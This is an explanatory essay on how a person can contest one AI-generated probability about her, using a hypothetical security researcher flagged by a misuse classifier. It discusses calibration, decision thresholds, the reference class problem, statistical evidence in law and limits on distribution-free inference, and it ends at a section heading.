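# Contesting a single probabilistic judgment made by an AI about one person

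## What a probability about one person claims, and what can be challenged

An individual probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely one outcome is for one person, such as that a defendant will reoffend, that a borrower will repay a loan, or that a user of an online service means harm. Courts, lenders, hospitals and technology companies get these numbers from statistical models and act on them. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists 47 systems that predict something about people's futures to make decisions about them. One of these, COMPAS, estimates whether a defendant will be re-arrested within two years or miss a court date, and it informs decisions about release and bail.

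A probability about one person differs from the odds on a dice roll because the outcome happens at most once. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give the example of Alice, who will either die within the next twelve months or not. Nobody can repeat her year a thousand times and count the deaths. Someone who thinks their own probability is wrong therefore can't test it by repetition and has to challenge it another way.

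Mara, a hypothetical security researcher, uses an AI company's model to study malicious software. The company's monitoring system assigns a probability of 0.10 that she is a malicious user. The company restricts every account with a probability above 0.05, so it restricts hers.

Mara's case has four parts, and an objection to one may not affect the others. The outcome is whether she really is malicious. The score is the system's output, 0.10. The threshold is the score above which the company acts, 0.05. The action is the restriction.

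### What a score of 0.10 means

Mara either has bad intentions or she doesn't, and that may already be settled, so it is fair to ask what a 10% chance could mean here. The psychologist Gordon Allport raised this question in 1942, in a passage that Recht (2025) quotes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Allport wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he is certain to reoffend or certain not to, and someone who knew all the causes could say which.

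A probability about one person can be useful even if Allport is right about the delinquent. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) treats a probability as the output of a prediction method and says its value lies in counting outcomes across a group. The outcome may already have happened, as long as the method has no access to the answer. The scores need to be calibrated, meaning that among all the people with a score of r, a fraction r turn out to have the outcome. Suppose 10,000 users have a score of 0.10. If the system is calibrated, about 1,000 of them are malicious, but calibration gives you that number, in Höltgen's words, "without telling you which ones".

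Suppose Mara proves that she is harmless. If the system is calibrated, about 9,000 of the 10,000 people it scores at 0.10 are harmless, and she has shown that she is one of them. That doesn't make her score wrong, just as a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 10% chance of rain. A count of the whole group could show that the score was wrong, for instance if 3,000 of the 10,000 turned out to be malicious, or only 50. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) point out in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that an individual forecast can be compared with only one observation, so calibration can be assessed only for a collection of forecasts.

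Her proof does show that the company restricted the wrong person. The company used the score because it did not know whether Mara was malicious. Once it knows she is not, it no longer needs the score in her case and has no reason of its own to keep the restriction.

An overseer with access to past cases can test the count. Höltgen calculates that if a system's predictions are off by 0.2 on average over a whole population, at most about 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would make the error look smaller than 0.05. The calculation assumes an unbiased sample, which would be hard to get here because the company would have to find out which of the 500 users really were malicious, including those it never investigated.

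A system can pass such a test and still give scores that are wrong for smaller groups. Suppose the 10,000 people are 5,000 hobbyists, of whom 900 are malicious, and 5,000 professional researchers, of whom 100 are. The score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated for the 10,000 together. But the rate among professionals is 0.02, and a system that used this fact would have left Mara alone. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), a paper on medical AI, states that calibration concerns groups of patients who receive the same output and by itself guarantees nothing about any one patient. Mara also belongs to many other groups with different rates, and the data do not determine which one to use (philosophers call this the reference class problem).

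### Where the threshold comes from

A score doesn't imply an action until someone decides how bad each kind of mistake is. In Höltgen's example, if getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella when it stays dry, it makes sense to take one whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.25.

The same reasoning works for Mara. Let the loss from restricting a harmless user be 1, and the loss from leaving a malicious user alone be β. If a user is malicious with probability p, restricting them has an expected loss of 1 − p and leaving them alone has an expected loss of βp, so restriction has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/(1 + β). *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this formula to the allocation of donor kidneys, counting a miss as half as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of two thirds. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*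 (2026) applies an equivalent formula to computer security alerts, in place of fixed cut-offs such as 0.5.

A threshold of 0.05 implies that β is 19. If the company chose its threshold by weighing harms at all, it treats missing one attacker as being as bad as restricting nineteen harmless users. On those terms, it makes sense to restrict all 10,000 people with a score of 0.10, because restricting them does 9,000 units of harm and leaving them all alone does 19,000. But the company knows in advance that about nine in ten of the people it restricts at this score have done nothing wrong.

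### Contestation and recourse

Mara can respond in two ways, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call recourse and contestation in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. In recourse, a person accepts the decision as correct and changes her circumstances to get a different one. In contestation, she argues that the decision is mistaken and should be reversed. A rejected borrower who pays off other debts and applies again is using recourse. If it works as intended, the new decision is favourable and the borrower really has become someone who will repay.

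For Mara, recourse would mean giving up her job, because she would have to stop sending the model samples of malicious code. It also makes little sense, since it is meant to make her a harmless user and she already is one.

Contesting a decision requires a standard of correctness, and Freiesleben and colleagues give two. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the truth about the person, which here means restricting Mara only if she is malicious. "Normative" refers to whatever principle the decision maker has adopted, whether or not it is a good one. A decision is epistemically correct if it matches what the person's data warrant, which depends on whether the true probability of the outcome, given her features, exceeds the threshold. The company has only a model's estimate of that probability, computed from whatever its records contain, and does not know the true probability or whether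 Mara is malicious.

A decision can meet one standard and fail the other. If Mara is harmless but 10% of users with her data are malicious, the decision is wrong about her but correct given her data. If she were malicious but her data warranted a probability of only 0.03, the company would have restricted the right person on evidence that didn't support it. A wrong score also doesn't always make the decision wrong. If her data warranted 0.06, the score of 0.10 would be much too high, but the restriction would still stand.

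Mara's challenge also depends on how much evidence she has to provide. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision, and they base their account of contestability on the first, lower standard. They also treat the relation between the parties as adversarial, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume a common aim and leave adversarial settings to future work. Mara's case has elements of both, because the company would presumably like to keep honest customers, but a malicious user would tell it the same story she does.

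### Three kinds of evidence for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the decision maker's own standards. They exclude explanations of the model's behaviour because, on their analysis, common explanation methods reveal at most an error somewhere among cases with data similar to the person's.

The simplest ground for a challenge is wrong data. Suppose the company's log attributes to Mara a batch of requests from someone else on a shared office network, and removing the batch lowers her score to 0.03. The company could then hardly defend the restriction without casting doubt on the model it relies on. A correction that lowered the score only to 0.07 would not change the outcome, because 0.07 is still above the threshold. To find such errors, Mara needs to see her record and learn what the system outputs for a corrected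 one. Huang and Grote similarly argue that when a bank holds an outdated debt figure for a mortgage applicant, the surest way to catch the mistake is to show her the file and ask if it is right.

Mara's record may be accurate and still leave out something important. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work Recht discusses. An actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence. For Mara, it might be a contract authorising her to attack a client's systems, if the monitoring system has no field for contracts.

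The odds that Mara is malicious are 1 to 9 at a probability of 0.10 and 1 to 19 at the threshold. To bring her down to the threshold, a contract like hers has to be a little over twice as common among harmless users with her data as among malicious ones, which is far short of proof of innocence. But the company probably has no figures on how common such contracts are in either group, and contracts can be forged. As Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, the burden then shifts to the individual, who must explain why the new fact changes the probability enough.

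They support hearing overruling evidence with a theorem that an ideal predictor using additional features makes no more errors, on average, than one without them. The proof counts every error equally, which fits a threshold of 0.5 but not Mara's lower one. Suppose the company leaves alone 200 users who each have a 0.04 probability of being an attacker, and so misses 8 attackers. A new feature then splits them into 100 users at 0.07 and 100 at 0.01. The company restricts the first group, and its errors rise from 8 to 94 (93 false alarms and one miss). If a miss counts as much as nineteen false alarms, though, the weighted total falls from 152 to 112. The argument for hearing new evidence therefore still holds at a low threshold if errors are weighted this way, but it doesn't guarantee that fewer innocent people will be restricted.

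Meehl thought that a clinician who is good at spotting broken legs may well predict better than the table, but that one should check how often the clinician's exceptions turn out to be right. The same applies to a reviewer who restores accounts on the strength of contracts like Mara's. If many of those accounts turn out to be malicious, such a contract is a weak reason to make an exception.

The remaining kind of evidence concerns the model itself. Developers make many choices in training a model, some of them arbitrary, such as the random seed. Different choices can produce models that perform about equally well overall but give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose the company trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 60 put Mara above 0.05 while 40 put her below it. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least 40 of the models are wrong.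 Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model drawn at random from such a set has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about what her data warrant, provided the data are accurate and the company has no good reason to prefer the model it deployed.

This seems weaker than a corrected record. The 40% describes the procedure before anyone looks at what the deployed model predicted, and it doesn't show that the 60 stricter models are mistaken. Even if all 100 models agreed, the company could still be wrong, because the models might share an error. By Huang and Grote's lower standard, a split like this is surely enough for a review. Whether it is enough for reversal depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt. Roth and colleagues suggest giving people the models disagree about either closer human attention or the most favourable prediction, which they think is practical if there are only a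 few such people.

### Challenging the threshold, or the use of a score

Someone who uses any of the three kinds of evidence takes the company's principles as given. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to those principles but accept that people can raise them, for example by arguing that a school's threshold for accusing students of cheating puts too many honest students at risk.

Mara could accept that the probability of 0.10 is exactly right and still object to the threshold of 0.05. If a missed attacker were only eight times as bad as a wrongful restriction, the threshold would be about 0.11 and she would keep her account. She could also object to the restriction itself. An identity check would burden a harmless user much less, so a company might reasonably require one at a low score and restrict accounts only at a higher score.

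Höltgen holds that we should justify policies rather than single actions, so the company could answer Mara that its rule does well over 10,000 users. But the company averages its mistakes over all of those users, whereas Mara has only one account. Höltgen acknowledges that someone facing a few grave decisions can't expect calibration to hold over so few, and may reasonably be more averse to risk.

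A more radical objection is that nobody should use such a score for this purpose. Wang and colleagues argue that systems which make decisions about people by predicting their futures are illegitimate by default, until the developer shows how the system avoids seven recurring flaws. Their argument concerns future events, so their points about the limits of predicting a life apply less directly to whether Mara is malicious now. Other parts fit her case well, including the flaw of a mismatch between what a system predicts and what its owner cares about. For example, a tool meant to find patients with high medical needs predicted their medical costs instead. If Mara's company trained its system on accounts that its staff had banned, then 0.10 is at best a calibrated probability of resembling a banned user, and the staff may have banned many researchers.

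Another flaw arises when the people in the training data differ from the people a system judges. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for pretrial detention decisions, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detain too many people. A system trained on ordinary consumers could make similar errors about security researchers.

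Mara is badly placed to establish any of this alone, because it takes data on thousands of other users. Huang and Grote treat such questions as part of justifying the model as a whole. They give the person the burden of finding the error in a decision about her, and the developer and the institution the burden of showing that the system is reliable enough to use on anyone.

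## Philosophical arguments about which group a person belongs to

Of all users with Mara's score of 0.10, 10% are malicious, but the rate is only 2% among security professionals with that score. Suppose the company also finds a rate of 0.5% among long-standing paying customers with the same score. Mara belongs to all three groups. With a threshold of 0.05, the company restricts her if it uses the 10% rate, but not if it uses either of the others.

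### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). A stock example is John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. An insurer would get one figure for his chance of living to sixty-one from data on fifty-year-old Englishmen and another from data on people with consumption. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named the problem and wrote, in a passage Höltgen quotes, that an individual "may be incorporated in many reference classes".

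Part of Mara's case is easy. The professionals with a score of 0.10 are a subset of all users with that score, so the 2% figure is based on the same information as the 10% figure, plus her profession. If the company knows her profession and has decent data on it, it has no obvious reason to use the 10% figure instead.

Choosing between the 2% and the 0.5% is harder, because some professionals are not long-standing customers and some long-standing customers are not professionals. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define the problem as one in which a person belongs to two groups with different rates and neither group lies inside the other. In their example, a thousand people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance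 that he didn't pay is 0.99 if we go by the whole crowd, 0.1 by the Boy Scouts and 0.33 by the Canadians.

These counts show that Alfred paid. Nine Boy Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone who paid must be in both groups, and only Alfred is. If eleven people had paid, we could not determine from the counts whether Alfred was one of them.

Counting doesn't help Mara in this way, because she can belong to two groups whose rates of malicious people are well below the threshold while the rate in their overlap is above it. As before, 5,000 of the people with her score are professionals, 100 of them malicious. Say that 2,000 are long-standing customers, 10 of them malicious. Only 100 people are both, and the company has never checked how many of those are malicious. There could be none, or the overlap could include all ten malicious customers, which would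 make the rate 10%. This might happen if attackers bought up old accounts from security firms.

Adding facts about Mara to narrow the group doesn't solve this, because nobody else resembles her in every respect. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers a man called Sam, whose life insurer wants to know his chance of dying within a year. With enough detail, Dawid notes, the matching group shrinks to Sam himself. In a group that contains only Mara, the frequency of malicious users is either 0 or 1, and the company can't tell which without already knowing whether she is malicious.

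Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rules out the class of one, but it gives no way to choose between professionals and long-standing customers if the company has good figures for both. Reliability is also a matter of degree. Suppose the company finds 40 past users who closely resemble Mara, and 2 of them were malicious. That is a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 17%. A larger group would give a more precise figure, but its members would be less like her, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how to balance precision against resemblance.

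### Whether another view of probability avoids the problem

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the view that probabilities are frequencies shares this problem with the other main interpretations of probability, which each have their own version of it. The classical interpretation counts equally possible outcomes, but two coin tosses have three outcomes if we only count heads and four if the order matters. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence one includes. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is a tendency of a physical set-up, and someone has to decide which features belong to the set-up.

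Subjectivists take a probability to be a person's degree of belief, or credence. They still face the problem, because they must say what the credence should be based on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes this point about medical risk. A doctor may call a patient's 10% risk a credence, but still needs to know which facts should determine it.

Hájek accepts that some versions of these interpretations avoid the problem. For example, if any consistent set of beliefs is allowed, no choice of group can be a mistake. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't make clear why anyone should use probabilities to guide their beliefs or actions. Adopting such an account wouldn't help the company much, because if the 0.10 is only its opinion, Mara can reasonably ask why her account should depend on it.

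Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B. The probability that Mara is malicious is 0.10 given her score, and 0.02 given her score and her profession. These figures don't contradict each other, and on Hájek's view there is no unconditional probability that she is malicious.

 

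Hájek concedes that someone who has to act must still choose which facts to condition on. But under the proposal, if the company tells Mara that she has a 10% chance of being malicious, she can reasonably ask which facts that probability is conditional on, and then why the company left out her profession.

### Reasoning from groups to individuals, and back

Dawid distinguishes reasoning from the group to the individual from reasoning in the other direction. In the first, we start with a frequency in the group and ask when it applies to a member. A strict frequentist requires the members to be identical in all relevant respects, which people never are. A weaker condition is exchangeability, which holds when we have no information that distinguishes the members, so shuffling their names would not change our probabilities.

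Even exchangeability can support several probabilities for the same person. In Dawid's example, a student called Karl is about to sit a statistics exam, and you know nothing in particular about the students or the exams. You could estimate his chance of failing from his failure rate in all his other exams or from the other students' failure rate in statistics. Both are legitimate, and they will usually differ. Ideally you would combine them, but Dawid says it is far from obvious how.

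Exchangeability also depends on what you know. The company can treat Mara as interchangeable with everyone who has a score of 0.10 only while it knows nothing relevant that sets her apart. Once it learns that she is a security professional, and that professionals with this score are rarely malicious, it loses its justification for the 10%. Mara can raise this objection without proving that 2% is the right number.

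In the individual-to-group approach, we start with forecasts for individuals and check them against what happens. Dawid tests them on groups of cases chosen using only the information the forecaster had, which he calls the information base. For example, we might take all the Tuesdays that followed two wet days and check whether a weather forecaster's average forecast chance of rain matches the share of those days on which it rained. Dawid shows that if two forecasters have the same information base and both pass every such test, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the sequence of cases goes on.

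This result is surprising because the frequencies determine the individual forecasts without anyone having to pick a reference class. But they do so only in the limit, and typically no one can compute the resulting values. The values also depend on the information base. If one company records its users' professions and another doesn't, both could pass every test on their own information and still give Mara different probabilities.

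Her objection therefore depends on what her file contains. If it lists her profession, the company can pick out the professionals with a score of 0.10, find that only 2% are malicious, and see that the score fails on information the company already had. If the file doesn't list her profession, the score may pass, and her complaint is that the company should have collected more information.

### Calibration within chosen groups

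The company might reply that it has found its scores calibrated within important groups, such as men and women. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration within each group doesn't imply that scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to, though many writers on algorithmic fairness say it does.

In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a risk score of 8 to people of different races, ages and sexes. Among those with this score, 80% of black people and 80% of white people have the outcome, as do 80% of 20-year-olds and 80% of 35-year-olds. But the score is not calibrated by sex. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8. Her probability of having the outcome is 80% if we treat her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we treat her as a woman, and 70% if we treat her as a 20-year-old white woman. We can't determine which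 of these probabilities to use from the fact that the algorithm is calibrated by race and age.

If race, age and sex were all that anyone knew about Emily, 70% would be the natural choice, since it is the rate for the group defined by all three. Hu's argument is stronger for real people, who have many features that nobody has tabulated. No imperfect system can be calibrated in every possible group, because one can always define a group made up of the people it gets wrong. Multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration in a large collection of overlapping groups, helps, but in Hu's view only to the extent that it approaches a solution to the reference class problem. And if we had a general method for finding each person's right group, we could look up that group's rate and wouldn't need the assurance that calibration is supposed to give.

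Hu considers two replies. The first is that calibration is a claim only about groups, such as that women's scores taken together mean the same as men's. Hu answers that an algorithm scores individual people, and that it is "cold comfort" to someone with a wrong score to hear that her group does well on average. The second reply, from the philosopher Brian Hedden, concerns unfairness to individuals because of their group membership. On this view, if scores are miscalibrated by race, a person with a misleading score suffers because of her race. Hu objects that she belongs to many other groups too, and that a statistic can't show which group, if any, explains how the algorithm treated her.

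Hu leaves open that calibration may matter for other reasons, such as finding problems that need investigating. But on Hu's argument, the company can't answer Mara by pointing to calibration among men and women, or among old and new accounts, unless it can also explain why those are the groups that matter in her case.

### The view that there is no real problem

Höltgen thinks that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On Höltgen's account, people construct every probability by choosing which facts about a situation to use and which model to apply to them, and there is no true probability for the result to match. Naming the reference class wouldn't determine the probability either, since two insurers can describe John Smith in the same way and use different mortality tables.

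Höltgen applies this to the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation, and Dawid had asked whether she was right to treat it as her own risk. Höltgen says she was, as long as we remember that the risk depends on a model. The method needs to be calibrated on the sets of cases we care about, and we can choose one that is.

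That moves the disagreement to whose concerns decide which sets matter. The company may care about its users as a whole, while Mara cares about professionals. But Höltgen's theory gives her an argument. Calibration lets a decision maker predict the total value of its decisions only if it holds on sets of equal utility, meaning sets of cases in which the same outcome matters equally. If a wrongful restriction means that a hobbyist loses an evening's entertainment but a professional loses her livelihood, the two belong in different sets. The company would then need scores calibrated separately for professionals, and a score of 0.10 is not calibrated for a group in which 2% are malicious.

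Roth and Tolbert take a middle position. They argue that statistical methods can reduce the problem for a system that makes predictions about many people, because widespread disagreement between two models can be used to correct at least one of them. They accept that the problem remains for a single person.

### Acting on statistics alone

Even if everyone agreed on the probability, it might be wrong to act on it. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed this problem in the 1986 article *Liability and Individualized Evidence*. In one of Thomson's cases, a cab injures a woman at night, and the only evidence about whose cab it was is that Red Cab runs six of every ten cabs in town. Civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely than not, and 60% meets that standard, yet most people think Red Cab shouldn't have to pay on this evidence. Thomson explains this by arguing that individualised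 evidence has a suitable causal connection to the fact it supports. The cab's colour causes a witness to say it was red, whereas Red Cab's market share has no such connection to the accident.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in 2012, which they call sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If a green cab had hit the woman, the witness would probably not have reported a red one, but Red Cab would still have had 60% of the market. They think sensitivity matters in law because of people's incentives to obey the law, and that courts shouldn't value it for its own sake.

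*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) illustrates the point about incentives with a concert where 99% of the audience have no ticket. If a court can convict you on that figure alone, buying a ticket doesn't protect you, so you have less reason to buy one.

Mara could use either test to object to parts of her score. Suppose it is high partly because she pays with a type of card that many attackers use. Her choice of card has no causal connection to any attack, and she would probably have the same card whether or not she was malicious. A request for help with a ransom note to a named hospital would be different, because hardly any harmless user would make it. So she can ask which features raised her score, and whether a harmless person in her position would have had them too.

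### The Shonubi sentencing

A well-known American case was decided on this distinction. Customs officers at Kennedy airport in New York arrested Charles Shonubi in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled, and the court found that he had made seven earlier trips, from which nobody had recovered any drugs. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight. When the appeal court rejected this, Weinstein made a new estimate from data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. The appeal court rejected that too, and Shonubi's final sentence was based only on the drugs he was caught with. Judge Newman's opinion for the appeal court required evidence "that points specifically to" conduct for which the defendant is responsible, as quoted in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*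 (Jorgensen, 2021).

In a 2001 article, *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?*, Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson objected that Shonubi belonged to many classes and that the statistical estimate took no account of doubt about which one to use. For example, he was also a toll collector, and toll collectors generally don't smuggle heroin, but that class is a poor choice because it ignores that he had been caught smuggling. Stronger candidates included smugglers who make repeated trips. Smugglers who get caught may also carry different amounts from those who don't.

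Mara could use either criticism. Following Newman, she could ask the company to point to something she did rather than what similar users did. Following Colyvan and colleagues, she could accept statistical evidence in principle and ask how much the 0.10 would change under other reasonable choices of group. In her case it falls as low as 0.005, which changes the company's decision.

### Jorgensen on fairness to the individual

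Jorgensen argues that the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of law, and doesn't object to statistical prediction as such. In Jorgensen's view, other people's wrongdoing doesn't justify placing extra burdens on someone who resembles them. Jorgensen derives three conditions for using a factor as a predictor in criminal law. People must be able to control the factor, they must be able to know that it counts against them, and any unavoidable burdens must be outweighed by benefits to the people who bear them.

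Jorgensen's conditions are meant for the state's use of criminal law, so they apply to a private company only by analogy. Restricting an account is also more like a search than a conviction, because the company doesn't claim that Mara is probably malicious. But the conditions cover searches and surveillance too, and each condition suggests an objection to the restriction. Sending samples of malicious code is part of Mara's job, so she has little real control over it. She may not know that the samples count against her. She benefits from a safer internet, but so does everyone else, and she is the one who loses her account.

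The company might object that attackers would exploit any list of factors it published. Jorgensen replies that the company needs to keep a factor secret only if people can easily change it while continuing the wrongdoing. An attacker can switch payment cards and continue, but someone who stops asking for help with breaking into a particular hospital has given up at least part of the attack. The company therefore loses little by announcing that such requests are one of the factors.

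Jorgensen also suggests that harming someone on the basis of a probability requires the probability to be resilient, meaning that little if any further information would bring it below the threshold. The more serious the harm, the more resilient the probability has to be. Mara's 0.10 is not very resilient, since learning a single fact, her profession, lowers it to 0.02.

### Whether all evidence is statistical

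A common reply to these arguments is that all evidence is statistical. We trust a witness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, and that is a frequency in a group. Witness testimony also has a reference class problem, because a witness may be good at identifying cars in general but bad at it in the dark.

The reply is right that individualised evidence relies on frequencies, but that doesn't make it the same as statistical evidence. Geddes compares two pieces of evidence that an Uber hit a pedestrian: the testimony of a witness who is 80% reliable, and the fact that 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. If Ubers and other cars were equally common where the witness was standing, each piece of evidence makes it 80% likely that the car was an Uber. But if the car was not an Uber, there was only a 20% chance that the witness would say it was, whereas the market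 share would still have been 80%. Someone who thinks that all evidence is statistical can accept this difference, because it is a difference in frequencies.

The same comparison shows how much Mara's own behaviour counts against her. Suppose that 60% of malicious hobbyists send the model samples of malicious code, and only 4% of harmless hobbyists do. Sending samples then multiplies the odds that a hobbyist is malicious by 15. Among professionals, who study such code as part of their job, suppose the figures are 95% and 90%. Sending samples then multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. The company can truthfully say that it is judging Mara by what she did, but it has to compare her with other professionals to know how strong that evidence is.

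## Proofs that data cannot confirm one person's probability

The rate among professionals fits Mara better than the rate among all users, but it is still a rate for a group. Even if the company knew the truth about every user it had scored, it could not confirm that her own probability is 0.10, 0.02 or any other number. Statisticians have proved this in several forms, and most of the proofs rely on one simple argument.

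### Two worlds with the same data

In the first world, each user with a score of 0.10 has a probability of 0.10 of being malicious. In the second world, someone rolled a ten-sided die for each of these users long ago. Those whose die showed a one have a probability of 1, and the rest have a probability of 0. The score is therefore right for every user in the first world but for none in the second.

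Suppose the company investigates three users and finds that the first is malicious and the other two are harmless. In the first world, the chance of this result is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081. In the second, the result occurs if the first user's die showed a one and the other two users' dice didn't, which also has a chance of 0.081. Any list of outcomes, however long, is equally likely in both worlds, because every new user comes with a new die roll. A statistical test's verdict depends only on the list of outcomes, so the chance of any given verdict is also the same in both worlds.

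The company can't tell the two worlds apart because each user has only one outcome. If it could observe each user twice, with a fresh outcome each time, the two outcomes would match 82% of the time in the first world and always in the second.

Roth and colleagues give a version with two possible worlds. Either every day has a 50% chance of rain, or God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time. The second world matches Allport's view of the delinquent, and outcomes alone could never show whether Allport was right.

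Many other sets of probabilities fit the data equally well. Half the users might have a probability of 0.20 and the other half 0, as long as nothing in the company's records is related to which half a user is in. If the riskier users had newer accounts, for instance, the company could discover the difference by comparing newer accounts with older ones.

Mara's own outcome hardly helps to confirm her probability of being malicious. It can strictly refute only a forecast of 1, if she is harmless, or a forecast of 0, if she is malicious. It can still favour one forecast over another, but she is only 1.09 times as likely to prove harmless if her probability was 0.02 as if it was 0.10 (0.98 divided by 0.90).

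### Why agreement in the long run doesn't settle it

Dawid's result is consistent with this because it says only that forecasters with the same information must eventually agree if they pass every test. In the second world, one forecaster could give everyone a probability of 0.10 while another, who had seen the dice, gave each person 0 or 1 and was always right.

Dawid's 1985 version covers only forecasts and tests that a computer program could produce. Roth and colleagues explain that a program almost certainly could not generate a list of random die rolls, so the result doesn't apply to the forecaster who saw the dice. The forecast of 0.10 for everyone passes the tests in both worlds. Dawid's result therefore identifies the best forecast that anyone could compute, but not which world we are in.

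Two forecasters who pass every test agree only in the limit, so they can still disagree substantially about any finite set of people, including Mara alone. There may also be no computable forecasts that pass all the tests.

### Coverage for everyone and coverage for each person

Many of the formal results are about ranges. A range covers a person if her outcome falls inside it. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor who tells a patient that a drug will lower her blood pressure by 10 to 15 units. The doctor's method has 95% marginal coverage if such statements come true for 95% of patients overall. It has 95% conditional coverage if they come true with 95% probability for patients with each combination of age, family history and symptoms.

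A method can reach its target marginal coverage and still fail for everyone in a minority. If 4% of patients are under 25 and the doctor is always wrong about them, the method still reaches 95% coverage as long as the doctor is right about 99% of the others.

Marginal coverage is easy to guarantee, though. In split conformal prediction, a statistician fits a model to some of the past cases and measures its errors on, say, 99 others. The range for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest error. If she comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it has a 95% probability of being one of the 95 smallest. This guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it holds whatever process generated the data.

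Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that any method with a distribution-free guarantee of conditional coverage must give ranges of infinite average length for people whose exact combination of features has no chance of recurring. Barber and colleagues restate the theorem for cases drawn independently from one population.

The proof again compares two populations, the real one and an imagined one that is identical except that everyone with features extremely close to one patient's has an absurd fall in blood pressure of 500 units. If this region of features is small enough, the past cases almost certainly include nobody from it, so the method gives the patient the same range in both populations. The range has to contain 500 with a probability of 95% in the imagined population, so it has to do so in the real one too. The same argument applies to every other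 number, and a range that contains each number with a probability of 95% has an infinite average length.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be more useful, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to provide it is to miss only 0.5% of all patients, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, the crude method makes the ranges about 43% wider. To extend the guarantee to groups as small as one in a thousand, it has to cover 99.995% of patients, which roughly doubles the width. Split conformal prediction would also need to measure errors on at least 19,999 cases before it could give a finite range.

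The guarantee becomes practical if someone limits the groups in advance, for example to men under 25, men aged 25 to 35 and so on. Whether the limit is tight enough depends on how rich the collection of groups is compared with the amount of data. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the groups can divide up in every possible way. For a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, they show that no method does better than the crude one once a version of the VC dimension that counts typical sets of cases is more than about twice the number of past cases. Multicalibration uses a similar restriction for scores.

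### How wide a range for Mara's probability has to be

Mara's outcome is yes or no, so the company would want a range for her probability, such as 0.08 to 0.12. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) worked out how short such ranges can be if they must contain the true probability for 95% of people, whatever the population. This requirement applies only on average over people, so the ranges can be wrong for some of them.

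Suppose everyone's probability really is 0.10. The company can't rule out the world of the dice, so its ranges have to work there too. In that world, a tenth of users are malicious and have a probability of 1, and the rest have a probability of 0. The ranges are allowed to miss the true probability for 5% of users. If they always include 0, they must also include 1 for at least half of the malicious users. The company can't tell which users are malicious, so its ranges must include 1 for at least half of all users.

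Barber's formula gives a minimum average width of 0.75 in this case. One way to achieve it is to give a random half of the users the whole range from 0 to 1, and each of the others a range from 0 to a random upper limit. These ranges include the company's threshold of 0.05 for 97.5% of users, so they don't help show which side of it Mara is on. If the ranges only have to be right for 90% of people, the minimum falls to 0.50.

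More data would not help, because the minimum doesn't depend on the number of cases. As Barber writes, "an infinite sample size does not lead to infinite precision". However, the theorem assumes that no exact record has any chance of recurring. If thousands of users had identical records, the company could count how many of them were malicious.

Short ranges are possible when an outcome is rare. If everyone's probability is 0.001, the minimum average width at 95% is 0.01. But in the corresponding world of dice, ranges this short would be wrong about every malicious user. The 95% guarantee would still hold because malicious users are only 0.1% of the total.

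### Why scores have to share bins

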